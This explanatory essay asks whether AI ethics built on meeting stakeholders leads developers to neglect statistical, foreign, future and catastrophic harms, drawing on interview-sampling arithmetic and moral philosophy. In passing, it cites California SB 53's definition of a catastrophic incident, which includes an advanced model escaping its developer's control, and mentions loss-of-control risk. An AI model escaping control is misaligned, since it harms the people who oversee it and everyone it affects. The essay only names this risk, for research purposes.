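# Whose harms AI developers notice when ethics depends on personal contact with stakeholders

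## What contact-based ethics asks of developers, and which harms it might miss

Many approaches to the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) ask developers to meet, interview or design with the people their systems affect. Contact-based ethics here means any approach that relies on developers meeting or hearing from affected people to learn which harms matter. Stakeholders are people who use a system, feel its effects or have a say in it. They include affected non-users, who never operate the system but whose lives it changes, such as rejected job applicants. One worry is that developers who learn about harm through contact may give too little weight to harms to people they are unlikely ever to meet.

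An imaginary company sells software for ranking job applicants. A blind recruiter tells the developers in an interview that her screen reader cannot read the ranking page, so she has to ask a colleague to do part of her job. The company's records show evidence of a second harm. Before the latest update, the software shortlisted 20 percent of applicants over fifty. It now shortlists 18 percent, although the applications are no weaker. If 500,000 people over fifty apply through the software each year, 10,000 of them miss a shortlist they would otherwise have made. None of them can know this, and the company cannot identify them among the 410,000 who were not shortlisted. The developers learned of the recruiter's problem by talking to her, but they will notice the harm to older applicants only if somebody calculates the change in the shortlisting rate.

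### What the approaches ask of a team

The word "stakeholder" came to software from the study of business. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) traces it to R. Edward Freeman, who argued in 1984 that a firm has obligations to everyone who can affect its purposes or be affected by them. Designers later applied this idea to AI systems instead of firms. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes several design traditions that AI teams draw on, five of which matter most for contact with stakeholders. Care ethics, a school of moral philosophy, adds a sixth approach.

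| Approach | Whom the team meets | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| User-centred design | End users | Finds out what users need, then has them assess designs |
| Service design | People who use a service and people it affects indirectly | Maps the service step by step to see whom each decision touches |
| Participatory design | Non-experts who will live with the system, often from groups with little power | Works with them in workshops, role-play and prototyping, and lets them contest what gets built |
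| Co-design | Stakeholders, across the whole project | Designs a particular product jointly with them |
| Value-sensitive design | Direct users and indirect stakeholders | Asks which values, and whose, the system should support, then turns them into design goals and constraints |
| Care ethics applied to AI | Particular people who depend on a decision, above all vulnerable ones | Attends to each person's circumstances instead of applying one rule to everyone |

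These approaches have different motives. Participatory design began in Scandinavian labour disputes and workplaces (*Co-Producing AI*, 2025), and it still aims to shift power towards people who lack it. User-centred design mostly aims to make a product that people can use. Care ethics goes back to Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, who argued in the 1980s that morality consists more in responding to particular people within relationships than in applying impartial principles. Its advocates in AI offer it as an answer to moral distance, the separation in space, time, culture or procedure between decision-makers and the people their decisions affect. For instance, a company that dismisses its delivery drivers by automated email never has to hear a driver explain why a week went badly.

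The approaches also differ in how much say they give stakeholders. Delgado and colleagues place them on a spectrum from consulting stakeholders to letting them own the project, and ask what is "on the table" in any exercise. A team that shows users two finished screens is much less likely to hear about a harm it did not expect than a team that lets residents decide whether a system should exist at all, though both have made contact.

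One of the main purposes of contact is to learn about unexpected harms. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines the guidance that public bodies and civil society groups issue to AI developers, and finds five expected benefits of involving stakeholders, including better anticipation of risks. *Which Humans?* (2025) gives the example of child welfare software. Developers who never talk to caseworkers, foster families or foster youth can build software that leads to unsafe decisions, because those people know things about a placement that the agency's data may not record.

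Contact-based ethics does not, in principle, exclude distant victims. In value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman introduced in 1996, a direct stakeholder is anyone who interacts with a system or its output, and an indirect stakeholder is anyone else it affects. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) lists future generations, animals and nature among the indirect stakeholders and requires developers to work with representatives of both direct and indirect stakeholders. Deciding whom to invite is harder. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that every human being could in theory be an indirect stakeholder. Designers using value-sensitive design therefore choose "key" stakeholders, largely at their own discretion.

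Their test case is a tool that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison qualifies as a stakeholder, since higher predictions could mean more prisoners, while a legislator who makes policy on such tools may not. They consider two tighter rules, one that admits only people to whom the system carries a moral or contractual obligation and another that puts people from marginalised groups first. Both rules keep the prison owner from getting priority. The gap that matters here is that neither rule sets priority by how many people are harmed or how badly.

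### Four ways to be out of reach

An identified victim is a particular known person whom a system harms or will harm, such as the blind recruiter. A victim can remain unknown to developers in at least four ways, each with a different obstacle to contact.

A diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of falling trust in online sources. Developers can easily meet the victims of a diffuse harm, and are probably among them, but an interview with any one victim reveals only a minor annoyance.

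A statistical harm is a rise in the rate of some bad outcome, where nobody can tell which cases the system caused. Each case may be serious, such as a lost job. The developers of the ranking software could interview a hundred rejected applicants over the age of fifty, hear painful stories from all of them, and still not learn whether the update caused any of the rejections. People harmed in this way are statistical victims, because the figures imply that they exist but nobody can identify them.

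Foreign victims live in a different country or culture from the developers. A university admissions model built around one country's grades may underrate applicants from a country where teachers rarely award the top mark. Developers can reach such people by paying for travel and translation, but only if it occurs to them that these people might be affected.

Future victims suffer the harm long after the design decision, and some of them are not yet born. A team can invite somebody to speak for them, but this is weaker than hearing from them directly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that future generations cannot penalise a company, so they also have no means of pushing back.

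Catastrophic risk combines several of these obstacles. It is a chance, often small or disputed, of harm to very many people at once. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, contains the text of California's Senate Bill 53, which sets a lower threshold than the word "catastrophic" suggests: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an advanced model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. After such an incident, the victims could be identified and would probably have lawyers. Beforehand, they are statistical, future victims, and some may well be foreign, so a developer trying to prevent the incident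 cannot interview them.

Systemic risk is harder to place because the term has several meanings. The most useful one here is a risk that arises from interactions among many systems, users and institutions rather than from one faulty product. In finance, the term usually means the collapse of a whole system through linked failures. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) follows the Act and counts loss of control over AI as a systemic risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control under malfunctions and reserves "systemic" for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A developer may hear about the same danger under either heading, so the label is a poor guide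 to what contact with stakeholders could reveal.

The character of these risks is a better guide. Uuk and colleagues say they rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), examines lawful design choices such as ranking, recommendation and nudging, whose effects accumulate across a population until they change how people behave and how markets work. Such harms are usually diffuse and partly in the future, and they may lack a victim in the ordinary sense. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) separates harm to individuals, groups and society, and uses biased facial recognition to illustrate all three. A person whom the police wrongly stop is harmed as an individual, and people of the same skin colour who are subject to the system are harmed as a group. The harm to society falls on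 everyone who has an interest in living under equal treatment, including people whom no camera ever scans, so no interviewee can report it as hers alone.

### Noticing a harm and giving it weight

Developers may fail to notice a distant harm, as when nobody at the ranking company compares shortlisting rates by age. Or they may notice it but give it little weight, as when somebody circulates the comparison and the team leaves it at the bottom of its list of priorities for a year. Smuha makes a similar distinction among people who might challenge a harm in court. Some never learn of the harm because the system is opaque (the "knowledge gap problem"), while others know of it but think it too small to be worth the cost of a challenge (the "threshold problem").

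The distinction matters because the two failures need largely different remedies. A team that has not noticed a harm needs better monitoring, or perhaps contact with a wider range of people, but more monitoring will not help a team that has already seen the figures and dismissed them. Much of the evidence does not separate the two. If a team fixes the screen-reader fault but not the age gap, an outside observer would have to find out whether anyone had seen the percentages to know which failure occurred. Contact could also reduce one failure while worsening the other. A single conversation with a rejected 58-year-old applicant might prompt the team to run the comparison, but her story might then carry more weight in the meeting than the 10,000 cases in that comparison.

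Psychologists have described three patterns relevant to how much weight people give a harm. Scope insensitivity means valuing the prevention of a harm about the same regardless of the number of victims. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims with the same need. Compassion fade is the reported decline in sympathy or help as the number of victims grows. All three concern people who already know about the harm, so they cannot explain why a team never looked for it.

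A rival explanation does not depend on psychology. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that companies will tend to spend too little on preventing harms to third parties, because those harms cost the company little. A firm with that incentive would neglect the applicants over fifty whether or not its developers had ever met a recruiter. The incentive might also influence which contacts it chooses, which is why Kallina and colleagues' survey of AI practitioners, which covers whom they involve and why, matters later on.

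### What would count as systematic underweighting

To say that developers give a harm too little weight, one needs some idea of the right weight. The usual starting point is expected harm, which multiplies the number of people exposed (*n*) by the probability that each suffers the harm (*p*) and by its severity (*s*):

H = n × p × s

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act tied high-risk status to two of these terms, severity and probability. It also warns that adding up harms across people assumes that one person's unit of harm equals another's. The result in the recruiting example depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose forty recruiters depend on screen readers, and being shut out of the ranking page is 50 times as bad as missing one shortlist. The recruiters' harm is then 40 × 50 = 2,000 units, while the applicants' harm from the age gap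 is 10,000 units, five times as large. If being shut out is 500 times as bad, the recruiters' total is 20,000 and the order reverses. The effort of repair also matters, since an afternoon's work on a web page may rightly come before a year's work on a model, even when the model does more damage.

A weaker benchmark avoids most of this. It compares cases with the same harm, number of victims and cost of repair that differ only in whether the developers have met a victim. If the developers' priorities change between the cases, contact is affecting how much weight they give the harm. Whether that is a mistake is a separate question, since some philosophers think people may, or even should, favour those they have a relationship with.

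Even a proven shortfall would not convict contact-based ethics, because every way of finding harms misses some. An audit of company records finds only what the company records. A panel of experts finds what experts worry about. The fair comparison is therefore between developers who rely on contact and similar developers who rely on something else, or on contact combined with something else. If W is the priority a team gives a harm, the charge of systematic underweighting needs two things to be true across many cases, and not just in one unlucky project:

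- For harms of equal cost to repair, the ratio of W for the distant harm to W for the near harm is lower than the ratio of their expected harms.
- That ratio of priorities is lower among teams that rely on contact than among comparable teams that do not.

One problem with the second condition is that contact might raise the priority of the near harm without changing that of the distant one. If the team has a fixed number of hours, the distant victims get less of its time. If meeting users persuades the company to hire two more engineers to work on the near harm, the distant victims lose nothing, although the ratio of time spent on distant versus near harm has fallen. So a study that reports only this ratio can't show whether anyone is worse off.

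The benchmark is weakest for catastrophic risks, because people disagree about *p*. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in ineffective measures, while waiting may leave society exposed. Two developers can give the same catastrophe very different priority, and both may be weighting it correctly by their own estimates of its probability. Low priority alone therefore does not show that a developer is underweighting the risk. Stronger evidence would be that her priority stayed low after her own estimate of the probability rose.

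No single kind of evidence can meet both conditions. Theoretical argument can help establish which harms a conversation is able to convey and whether favouring the people one meets is an error, but it cannot measure how often developers neglect anyone. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as the number of victims or the presence of a photograph, but a participant with one decision to make is in a different position from an engineer with a backlog, a manager and a deadline. Interviews and surveys can cover real teams, though they depend on what people remember and are willing to report, and nobody can report a harm she failed to notice. Documented engineering cases can show that a team changed its plan after meeting victims. They seldom show what the team would have done without the meeting, and the published cases tend to be dramatic. If teams find more harms when they try a remedy,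 such as a checklist that makes them consider people who are not present, the trial can show that they had been missing some. It cannot by itself show that contact was the reason.

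## What a conversation with stakeholders can and cannot reveal

Users know things that developers do not, so developers can learn from talking to them. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, argue that people treat others worse when they cannot see them, and that AI puts more people out of sight. If they are right, meeting stakeholders also improves a developer's judgement.

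### The moral distance argument

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin start from a claim the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made in a study of the Holocaust. He argued that it is hard to harm a person we are touching, but that cruelty gets easier as victims become more remote, and is quite easy when we neither see nor hear them. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin call this remoteness "proximity distance", and it can be physical, temporal or cultural. AI can add to all three. Automated dismissals, like those of the delivery drivers, add physical distance. Temporal distance arises because time passes between building a model and using it, and new data can change the model's behaviour after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016, was producing offensive language within hours. A team may also add cultural distance by building its own culture's standards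 into a model that people in other countries then use.

Bureaucratic distance comes from the way organisations work. Managers press developers to cut costs, and staff may defer to a model's output as they would to a superior. Long processes split a decision among so many people that nobody feels responsible for the result, and a model that nobody can interpret makes it even harder to tell who made a mistake. Rigid rules also create distance. If a university judges students by grades alone, it will treat a student whose marks fell while she cared for a sick parent like any other student with low marks.

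Both forms of distance turn a person into an abstraction, such as a score. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin think this worsens decisions partly because a score does not arouse the empathy that a face would. The decision-maker also knows less. A manager assessing a delivery driver may have driven the same route and can work out what a late parcel means, while an automated system has only the rating. They mention a mother Amazon dismissed after its app told her she was doing a "great" job.

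Care ethics appeals to them because it would undo this abstraction by having developers attend to particular people and let those people speak. They offer it as a supplement to principles, and they grant that distance makes it easier for a decision-maker to be impartial.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin make a conceptual argument and do not measure what any developer does. Even if their argument is sound, an interview can bring a developer closer only to the person she interviews. It does little to reduce bureaucratic distance, because she returns to the same manager and deadline. The remedy is also hard to extend to statistical victims, who never become particular people to anyone. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin want developers to consider the interests of people who are not present, but a developer can respond to an absent person's circumstances only if she has another way to learn about them.

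### Harms nobody had thought to measure

There is better evidence that contact with stakeholders can show a team it has been measuring the wrong thing. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), researchers used comic panels to explain an algorithm that a county already used in its homeless services. They showed them to frontline workers and homeless people, who had had little chance to learn about the system or comment on it. Participants questioned its proxy variables, recorded facts that stand in for outcomes the county cannot measure directly. They also worried that the algorithm served the county's interests more than the needs and safety of homeless people. An ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed both problems, because it would have compared the algorithm's predictions with those same proxies.

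Contact with stakeholders can also change what a developer counts as harm. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which introduces a dataset for detecting toxic language, cites evidence that African American and LGBTQ+ annotators label language aimed at their own communities differently from outsiders. If a company relies on outsiders' labels, counting more posts will not correct its total of toxic ones. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) makes a similar argument about image generators, using guidelines grounded in particular communities. It also reports that this approach has limitations, including that many communities have very little data to train a detector on.

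### How many interviews it takes

These examples show that conversations can reveal hidden harms, but not how often they do. A simple model helps. Suppose a share *p* of people suffer a harm, and each sufferer recognises it and mentions it in an interview with probability *r*. One interview with a randomly chosen person then reveals the harm with probability *pr* and misses it with probability 1 − *pr*. All of *n* independent interviews miss it with probability (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reveals it is:

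P = 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

| Share of people who suffer the harm (*p*) | 30 interviews, every sufferer reports it (*r* = 1) | 30 interviews, one sufferer in five reports it (*r* = 0.2) | Interviews needed for a 95% chance when *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 45% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 6% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.6% | 2,995 |
| No present victim | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Rare harms can still have many victims. If a product has 200 million users, a harm that affects one in 1,000 of them has 200,000 victims, but a developer who interviewed 30 users at random would have a 97% chance of meeting none of the victims.

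The value of *r* depends on the harm. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 American adults short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. In one, a user asks for a nut-free recipe and gets one that contains nuts. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as a developer's improper collection of data. The survey measured awareness in imagined situations, so it cannot supply a figure for *r*, but it suggests that *r* is lower for harms that begin before the chatbot produces its output. Li and colleagues left out the resources that AI consumes because their use does not tend to show in a single interaction. An interviewer who asks people only about their own use of a chatbot would also have difficulty learning about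 this problem.

Some people know about a harm but have no wish to complain, which Smuha calls the "egocentrism problem". A user may happily trade her data for a convenient service, even though a company can use that data to target somebody else. The person targeted is then the one with the complaint, and may never have used the service.

The zeros in the bottom row of the table apply to people describing what has happened to them. Interviewees can also describe worries about things that have not happened to anyone. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) describes interviews that the company's model, Claude, conducted with 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. When asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to what they value, 6.7 percent raised existential risk, for example from AI that people can no longer control. If a team asked 30 such users the same question, there would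 be about an 88 percent chance that at least one would mention existential risk.

Contact with stakeholders can put a well-known catastrophic risk on a team's agenda. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the catastrophe is, since most users have no more evidence than the developers do. Anthropic found that people spoke more speculatively about more systemic or long-term impacts. Its interviewer reached only active Claude users, so a rejected job applicant who had never used Claude could not take part.

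### Extra cases that nobody can pick out

Interviews cannot identify the victims of a statistical harm, even when those victims are alive and willing to talk. For example, a serious illness might normally strike 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and something about a chatbot might raise the rate to 11 among its 200 million users. In a year, 22,000 users would then fall ill instead of 20,000. Each patient would have a 1 in 11 chance of being one of the 2,000 extra cases, and none of them could find out whether they were. Some might suspect the chatbot, but patients who would have fallen ill anyway might suspect it too.

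More interviews would not solve this. A project as large as Anthropic's would expect to meet about eight patients at the old rate and nine at the new one, while chance alone commonly moves such a count by about three in either direction. To detect the change, somebody has to compare the rate among people who use the chatbot with the rate among similar people who do not. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group, *m*, is:

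m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] ÷ (q₂ − q₁)²

Here *q₁* is 0.00010 and *q₂* is 0.00011. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, which means one comparison in 20 gives a false alarm when there is no real difference. The figure 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, known as 80 percent power. The answer is about 16 million people per group. A company with 200 million users could in principle withhold a new feature from 16 million of them, but it would also need medical records that it probably does not have.

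Many statistical harms are far easier to detect. By the same formula, detecting the fall from 20 to 18 percent in the recruiting example takes only about 6,000 applicants over fifty from before the update and 6,000 from after it. The company receives that many such applications in less than five days and already has the shortlisting results.

### Choosing whom to ask

Competent researchers use purposive sampling, which means choosing people who are likely to have something relevant to say, instead of interviewing at random. This raises *p*, the probability that an interviewee is affected by the harm. Suppose a fault troubles only one recruiter in 1,000 overall, but four in five of those who use a screen reader. If everyone affected mentions it, two interviews with screen-reader users will reveal the fault with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent. Thirty random interviews have about the same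 chance of revealing a harm that affects one person in ten.

Seeking out the affected group works very well when a harm is concentrated in one group and the team already suspects which one. It helps much less when a harm is spread evenly across the population, because there is no group to seek out. In the illness example, the team could limit its interviews to patients, but ten in every eleven would have fallen ill anyway. With a diffuse harm, *p* is already high, and the obstacle is a low *r*, because hardly anyone thinks to mention a minor annoyance.

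Another reply is that advocates and experts can speak for people who are absent. An adviser at a charity who has dealt with 3,000 job seekers can tell a team about all of them in an afternoon. If they were typical job seekers and told her everything, there would be about a 95 percent chance that she had heard of a harm that affects one in 1,000. People usually go to an adviser because something has gone wrong, which makes her even more useful. But she hears only from people who recognised a problem, and the applicants over fifty could not recognise theirs. Advocates can also speak for future generations, who cannot correct them if they are wrong.

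Smuha also draws on European Union environmental law, which lets members of the public comment on a project's environmental impact assessment without showing that the project would harm them personally. She proposes a similar right for AI systems that could damage society, which would let people raise harms that no individual can claim as their own. People would still have to know about those harms, which is one reason she wants a public body to monitor AI's effects, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution.

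### What counting misses

For statistics, the equivalent of *r* is the chance that somebody records the outcome and makes the right comparison. If the recruiting company does not know its applicants' ages, none of its reports will show the age gap. Some harms are also hard to count. Smuha notes that an oil spill is much easier to measure than damage to the rule of law, although she thinks investigators can break that damage down into more concrete elements.

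Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on what journalists report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say that these databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, with too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse and systemic harms. Readers may mistake the missing data for an absence of harm. Interviews can have a similar bias because a dramatic event is easier to recount than a gradual harm. Developers who add a database to their interviews may therefore still miss the same harms.

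The raw counts can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from three entries that each described many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. The increase is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous. To judge that, one would have to account for how much people used chatbots and how readily they reported harm.

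*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be "unobservable at the individual level". One entry concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to viewers who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public life could be serious. The database's editors include such incidents but find them among the hardest to analyse and compare. They add that it may never be possible to establish whether a particular harm would have happened without the AI system, and that mandatory reporting would not remove this uncertainty.

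Developers' own tests also miss some harms. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) reviewed the tests then in use for language models and found that they concentrated on short passages and on harm to the people a text describes. Such tests do not cover harm to a reader who acts on bad advice. The paper also warned that similar tests would be hard to build in other languages, partly because the software that detects toxic text does not work well in all of them. A developer's tests can therefore miss foreign victims for much the same reason that its interviews do.

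### What experts fail to imagine

Unlike interviews and statistics, expert lists can include harms that don't yet have any victims. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) set out 21 risks in six areas when far fewer people used such models. But a list can contain only what its compilers think of. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which sorts risks collected from many earlier documents, began with categories designed for language models. When its compilers tried to classify another 100 risks, they had to widen some categories and add others, including one for the welfare and rights of AI systems.

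A larger panel does not necessarily fix this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists, 79 percent of them from Europe or North America, rated risks in 24 fixed categories. The severity scale covered harm to people and institutions, so the study could not properly assess harm to AI systems. The paper warns that the low ratings for that risk do not mean it is unimportant. It also acknowledges that experts may find it easier to picture a severe security incident than an equally severe but gradual social or economic change. If so, the panel would tend to underrate the slow, diffuse harms that incident databases also miss.

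Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, studied what researchers write when they have to imagine harms for themselves. That year NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking for a statement of each paper's possible harms. In the 35 papers they examined, some researchers wrote as if harm meant only war or mass disaster, and concluded that their own work, which involved neither, posed no foreseeable risk. Others overlooked vulnerable groups or left the ethics to whoever would use the work. This is some evidence against the view that contact makes developers neglect distant harms, because these researchers were writing about their work in the abstract and several still overlooked ordinary individuals. But the sample was small, and there was no comparison with researchers who had met stakeholders.

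Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that checklists are the answer, because a list of familiar harms may narrow what people look for. They recommend consulting the people whom an application may affect, along with specialists such as social workers, both during design and when problems appear later. In one of their examples, developers built software to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and others later used such software to predict suicidal intent. The original developers had no particular reason to consult people at risk of suicide. That reason arose only with the new use, and by then a different team was responsible for deciding whether to consult anyone.

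## Whether it is a mistake to favour the people one meets

Suppose the developers of the ranking software know about both problems and still put the blind recruiter, whom they have met, ahead of the 10,000 older applicants, whom they have not. Moral philosophers disagree about whether this gives the applicants too little weight.

### Individual and statistical lives

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the basic distinction between an individual life and statistical deaths in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation to live until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. But if they heard that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise very slightly, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks"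 (quoted in Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997, *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*).

Schelling wanted a way to value statistical lives. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that in 1950 worked out a bombing plan for the US Air Force and gave the lives of the aircrews no weight, because nobody knew how to price them. The Air Force's leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Schelling proposed asking what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If each of a million people would pay $50 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, removing it is worth $50 million, or $5 million per expected death. This value is the same whether or not an official has met any of them.

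In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for what *The rule of rescue* (2003) describes as an imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. Rescuing 33 miners trapped 700 metres underground at Copiapó, Chile, in 2010 took 69 days and cost between $10 million and $20 million. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, thinks a government that had spent the money on safer mines instead would have seemed harsh, even if it had saved more lives. He adds that sympathy explains the impulse to rescue but doesn't justify it. People sympathise more easily with a nice-looking mother of two than with an unemployed patient who has few friends, but that is no reason to treat her first.

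### One certain death against a million small risks

Suppose an official can either save one person from certain death or, at the same cost, remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. An official who adds up harms across people will choose the million, because that prevents 10 expected deaths (1,000,000 × 0.00001) instead of one.

Contractualists reject adding up harms across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if the agent can justify it to each person separately, so the strongest individual claim wins. Sparing any number of people a headache cannot outweigh saving Ann's life, because none of them has a claim nearly as strong as hers. The theory's implications are less clear when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick answers with ex ante contractualism, in which the agent discounts each person's claim by the probability of the harm before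 the decision. The one person's claim then counts as a whole death, and each of the million has a claim 100,000 times weaker. Since claims do not add up, an official who followed only this principle would save the one.

Frick's main argument, which Rüger (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses a choice between vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, and anyone choosing for a single child would take it. Frick concludes that an official choosing for all of them should take it too, although about 1,000 will die, because she can tell every child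 that she did what was best for that child. She could not say this if she chose a third vaccine that she knew would not work for 1,000 children whose names she had.

Ex post contractualists compare the claims people will have once the outcome is known. In the official's case, somebody among the million will almost certainly die, and her complaint will be as strong as the one person's. When complaints are equally strong, many contractualists favour the side with more of them. If the million risks are independent, the chance of at least two deaths is 99.95 percent, so these contractualists would favour protecting the million.

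The answer changes if the risk is instead a 1 in 100,000 chance of a single accident that kills all million people.

| How the official compares claims | Independent risks | One accident that kills all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up expected deaths | Protects the million (10 against 1) | Protects the million (10 against 1) |
| Takes the strongest claim before the outcome is known (ex ante) | Saves the one | Saves the one |
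| Takes the claims of those who turn out to die, with numbers breaking ties (ex post) | Protects the million | Probably saves the one |

The last entry follows from Rüger's suggestion that ex post contractualists should consider how likely it is that enough people will die to outweigh the identified person. If everyone shares the same fate, the chance that nobody dies is 99.999 percent. Many catastrophic risks are roughly like this. More philosophers therefore side with a developer who puts a known person ahead of a small chance of catastrophe than with one who puts a known person ahead of a statistical harm with the same expected number of deaths. Tomi Francis rejects both contractualist methods and argues that one should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people, even if a few others then certainly suffer the same harm.

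### Objections to each answer

The usual objection to adding up harms across people is that it ignores the separateness of persons. If two people each have a toothache, neither feels twice the pain. This is a good reason not to let many people's headaches outweigh Ann's life, but it has much less force in the official's case, because each of the expected deaths would fall entirely on one person.

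Frick himself raises one of the main problems with the ex ante view. Suppose a rescue would save one trapped miner, while the same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 others. Frick would save the trapped miner, even though reducing the risk would be expected to save two lives. With 1,000 other miners, it would be expected to save 20, and the ex ante view still implies saving the one. Frick concedes that this "goes too far" and allows other considerations, such as the total loss of life, to override the view. He could therefore choose the million in the official's case too. Rüger replies that a theory is not worth much on its own if it has to be supplemented whenever it gives the wrong answer.

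The ex ante view also makes the right decision depend heavily on what the decision-maker knows. Rüger imagines that the official has tested the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom a vaccine cannot work, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. The same number of children will die, yet the ex ante view now allows a vaccine that it forbade while she had the list. Frick would require her to find out who they are if the test were simple and free, but not if it were extremely expensive. Żuradzki (2018) points out in *The normative significance of identifiability* that the right decision might then depend on how keen she is to learn who the victims are. A software company could keep its victims' claims weak by not finding out who they are.

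Other defences of favouring identified people apply to fewer cases. In one of Żuradzki's cases, Alice will die unless somebody helps her, and so will one of her four friends, though nobody can tell which. Norman Daniels, who edited a 2015 collection on the subject with I. Glenn Cohen and Nir Eyal, would help Alice because the risk is concentrated on her, while each friend has a 75 percent chance of surviving anyway. Żuradzki changes the case so that all five will die without help, and the rescuer can save either one known man or one of the other four, without knowing which. A rescuer who shares Daniels's concern for spreading chances fairly should now favour the unknown man.

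Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, favours Alice for a different reason. Rescuing her greatly benefits one person, while rescuing an unknown friend only improves the odds of four. He limits this to cases where there is no fact about which friend would have died, and he thinks two statistical lives outweigh one identified life, so he would presumably choose the million. Zameska goes further in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, arguing that only actual people can give the reasons contractualists care about, and that claims certain to belong to somebody should therefore take priority over claims that may belong to nobody.

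Having met the person doesn't matter in any of these arguments. Alice's claim is strong because of what will happen to her, and would be equally strong if she were a name on a list. Jenni and Loewenstein separate several features that usually occur together when a victim is identified, including vividness, certainty and the concentration of risk in a small group. An interview mostly adds vividness. Jenni and Loewenstein think there may be a case for caring about how risk is distributed, but that a policy of favouring familiar victims would make help depend on media coverage.

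The recruiter may still deserve to come first. If missing one shortlist is a harm of one unit, and being shut out of the ranking page is 50 times as bad, her claim is 50 units. Each applicant over fifty faces an extra 2 percent chance of missing a shortlist, so each has a claim of 0.02 units before the outcome and at most 1 after it. Contractualists who compare individual claims, whether before or after the outcome, would help the recruiter first, even if she had complained anonymously. On the same assumption, someone who added up the harm would help the applicants.

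### Relationships and empathy

Care ethicists, unlike contractualists, value the relationship itself. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings describes care as a relation between two people, in which the carer gives the other person her full attention and treats their needs as reasons to act, and the other person completes the relation by responding. Since this cannot happen with people out of reach, Noddings denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in Africa if it meant abandoning those she already had to care for. She did accept an obligation to a stranger who turns up in need, which is roughly the recruiter's position when she tells the developers about her screen reader. In *Starting at Home* (2002), Noddings gave more importance to "caring about" distant people, mainly as a motive for building institutions that let somebody closer care for them.

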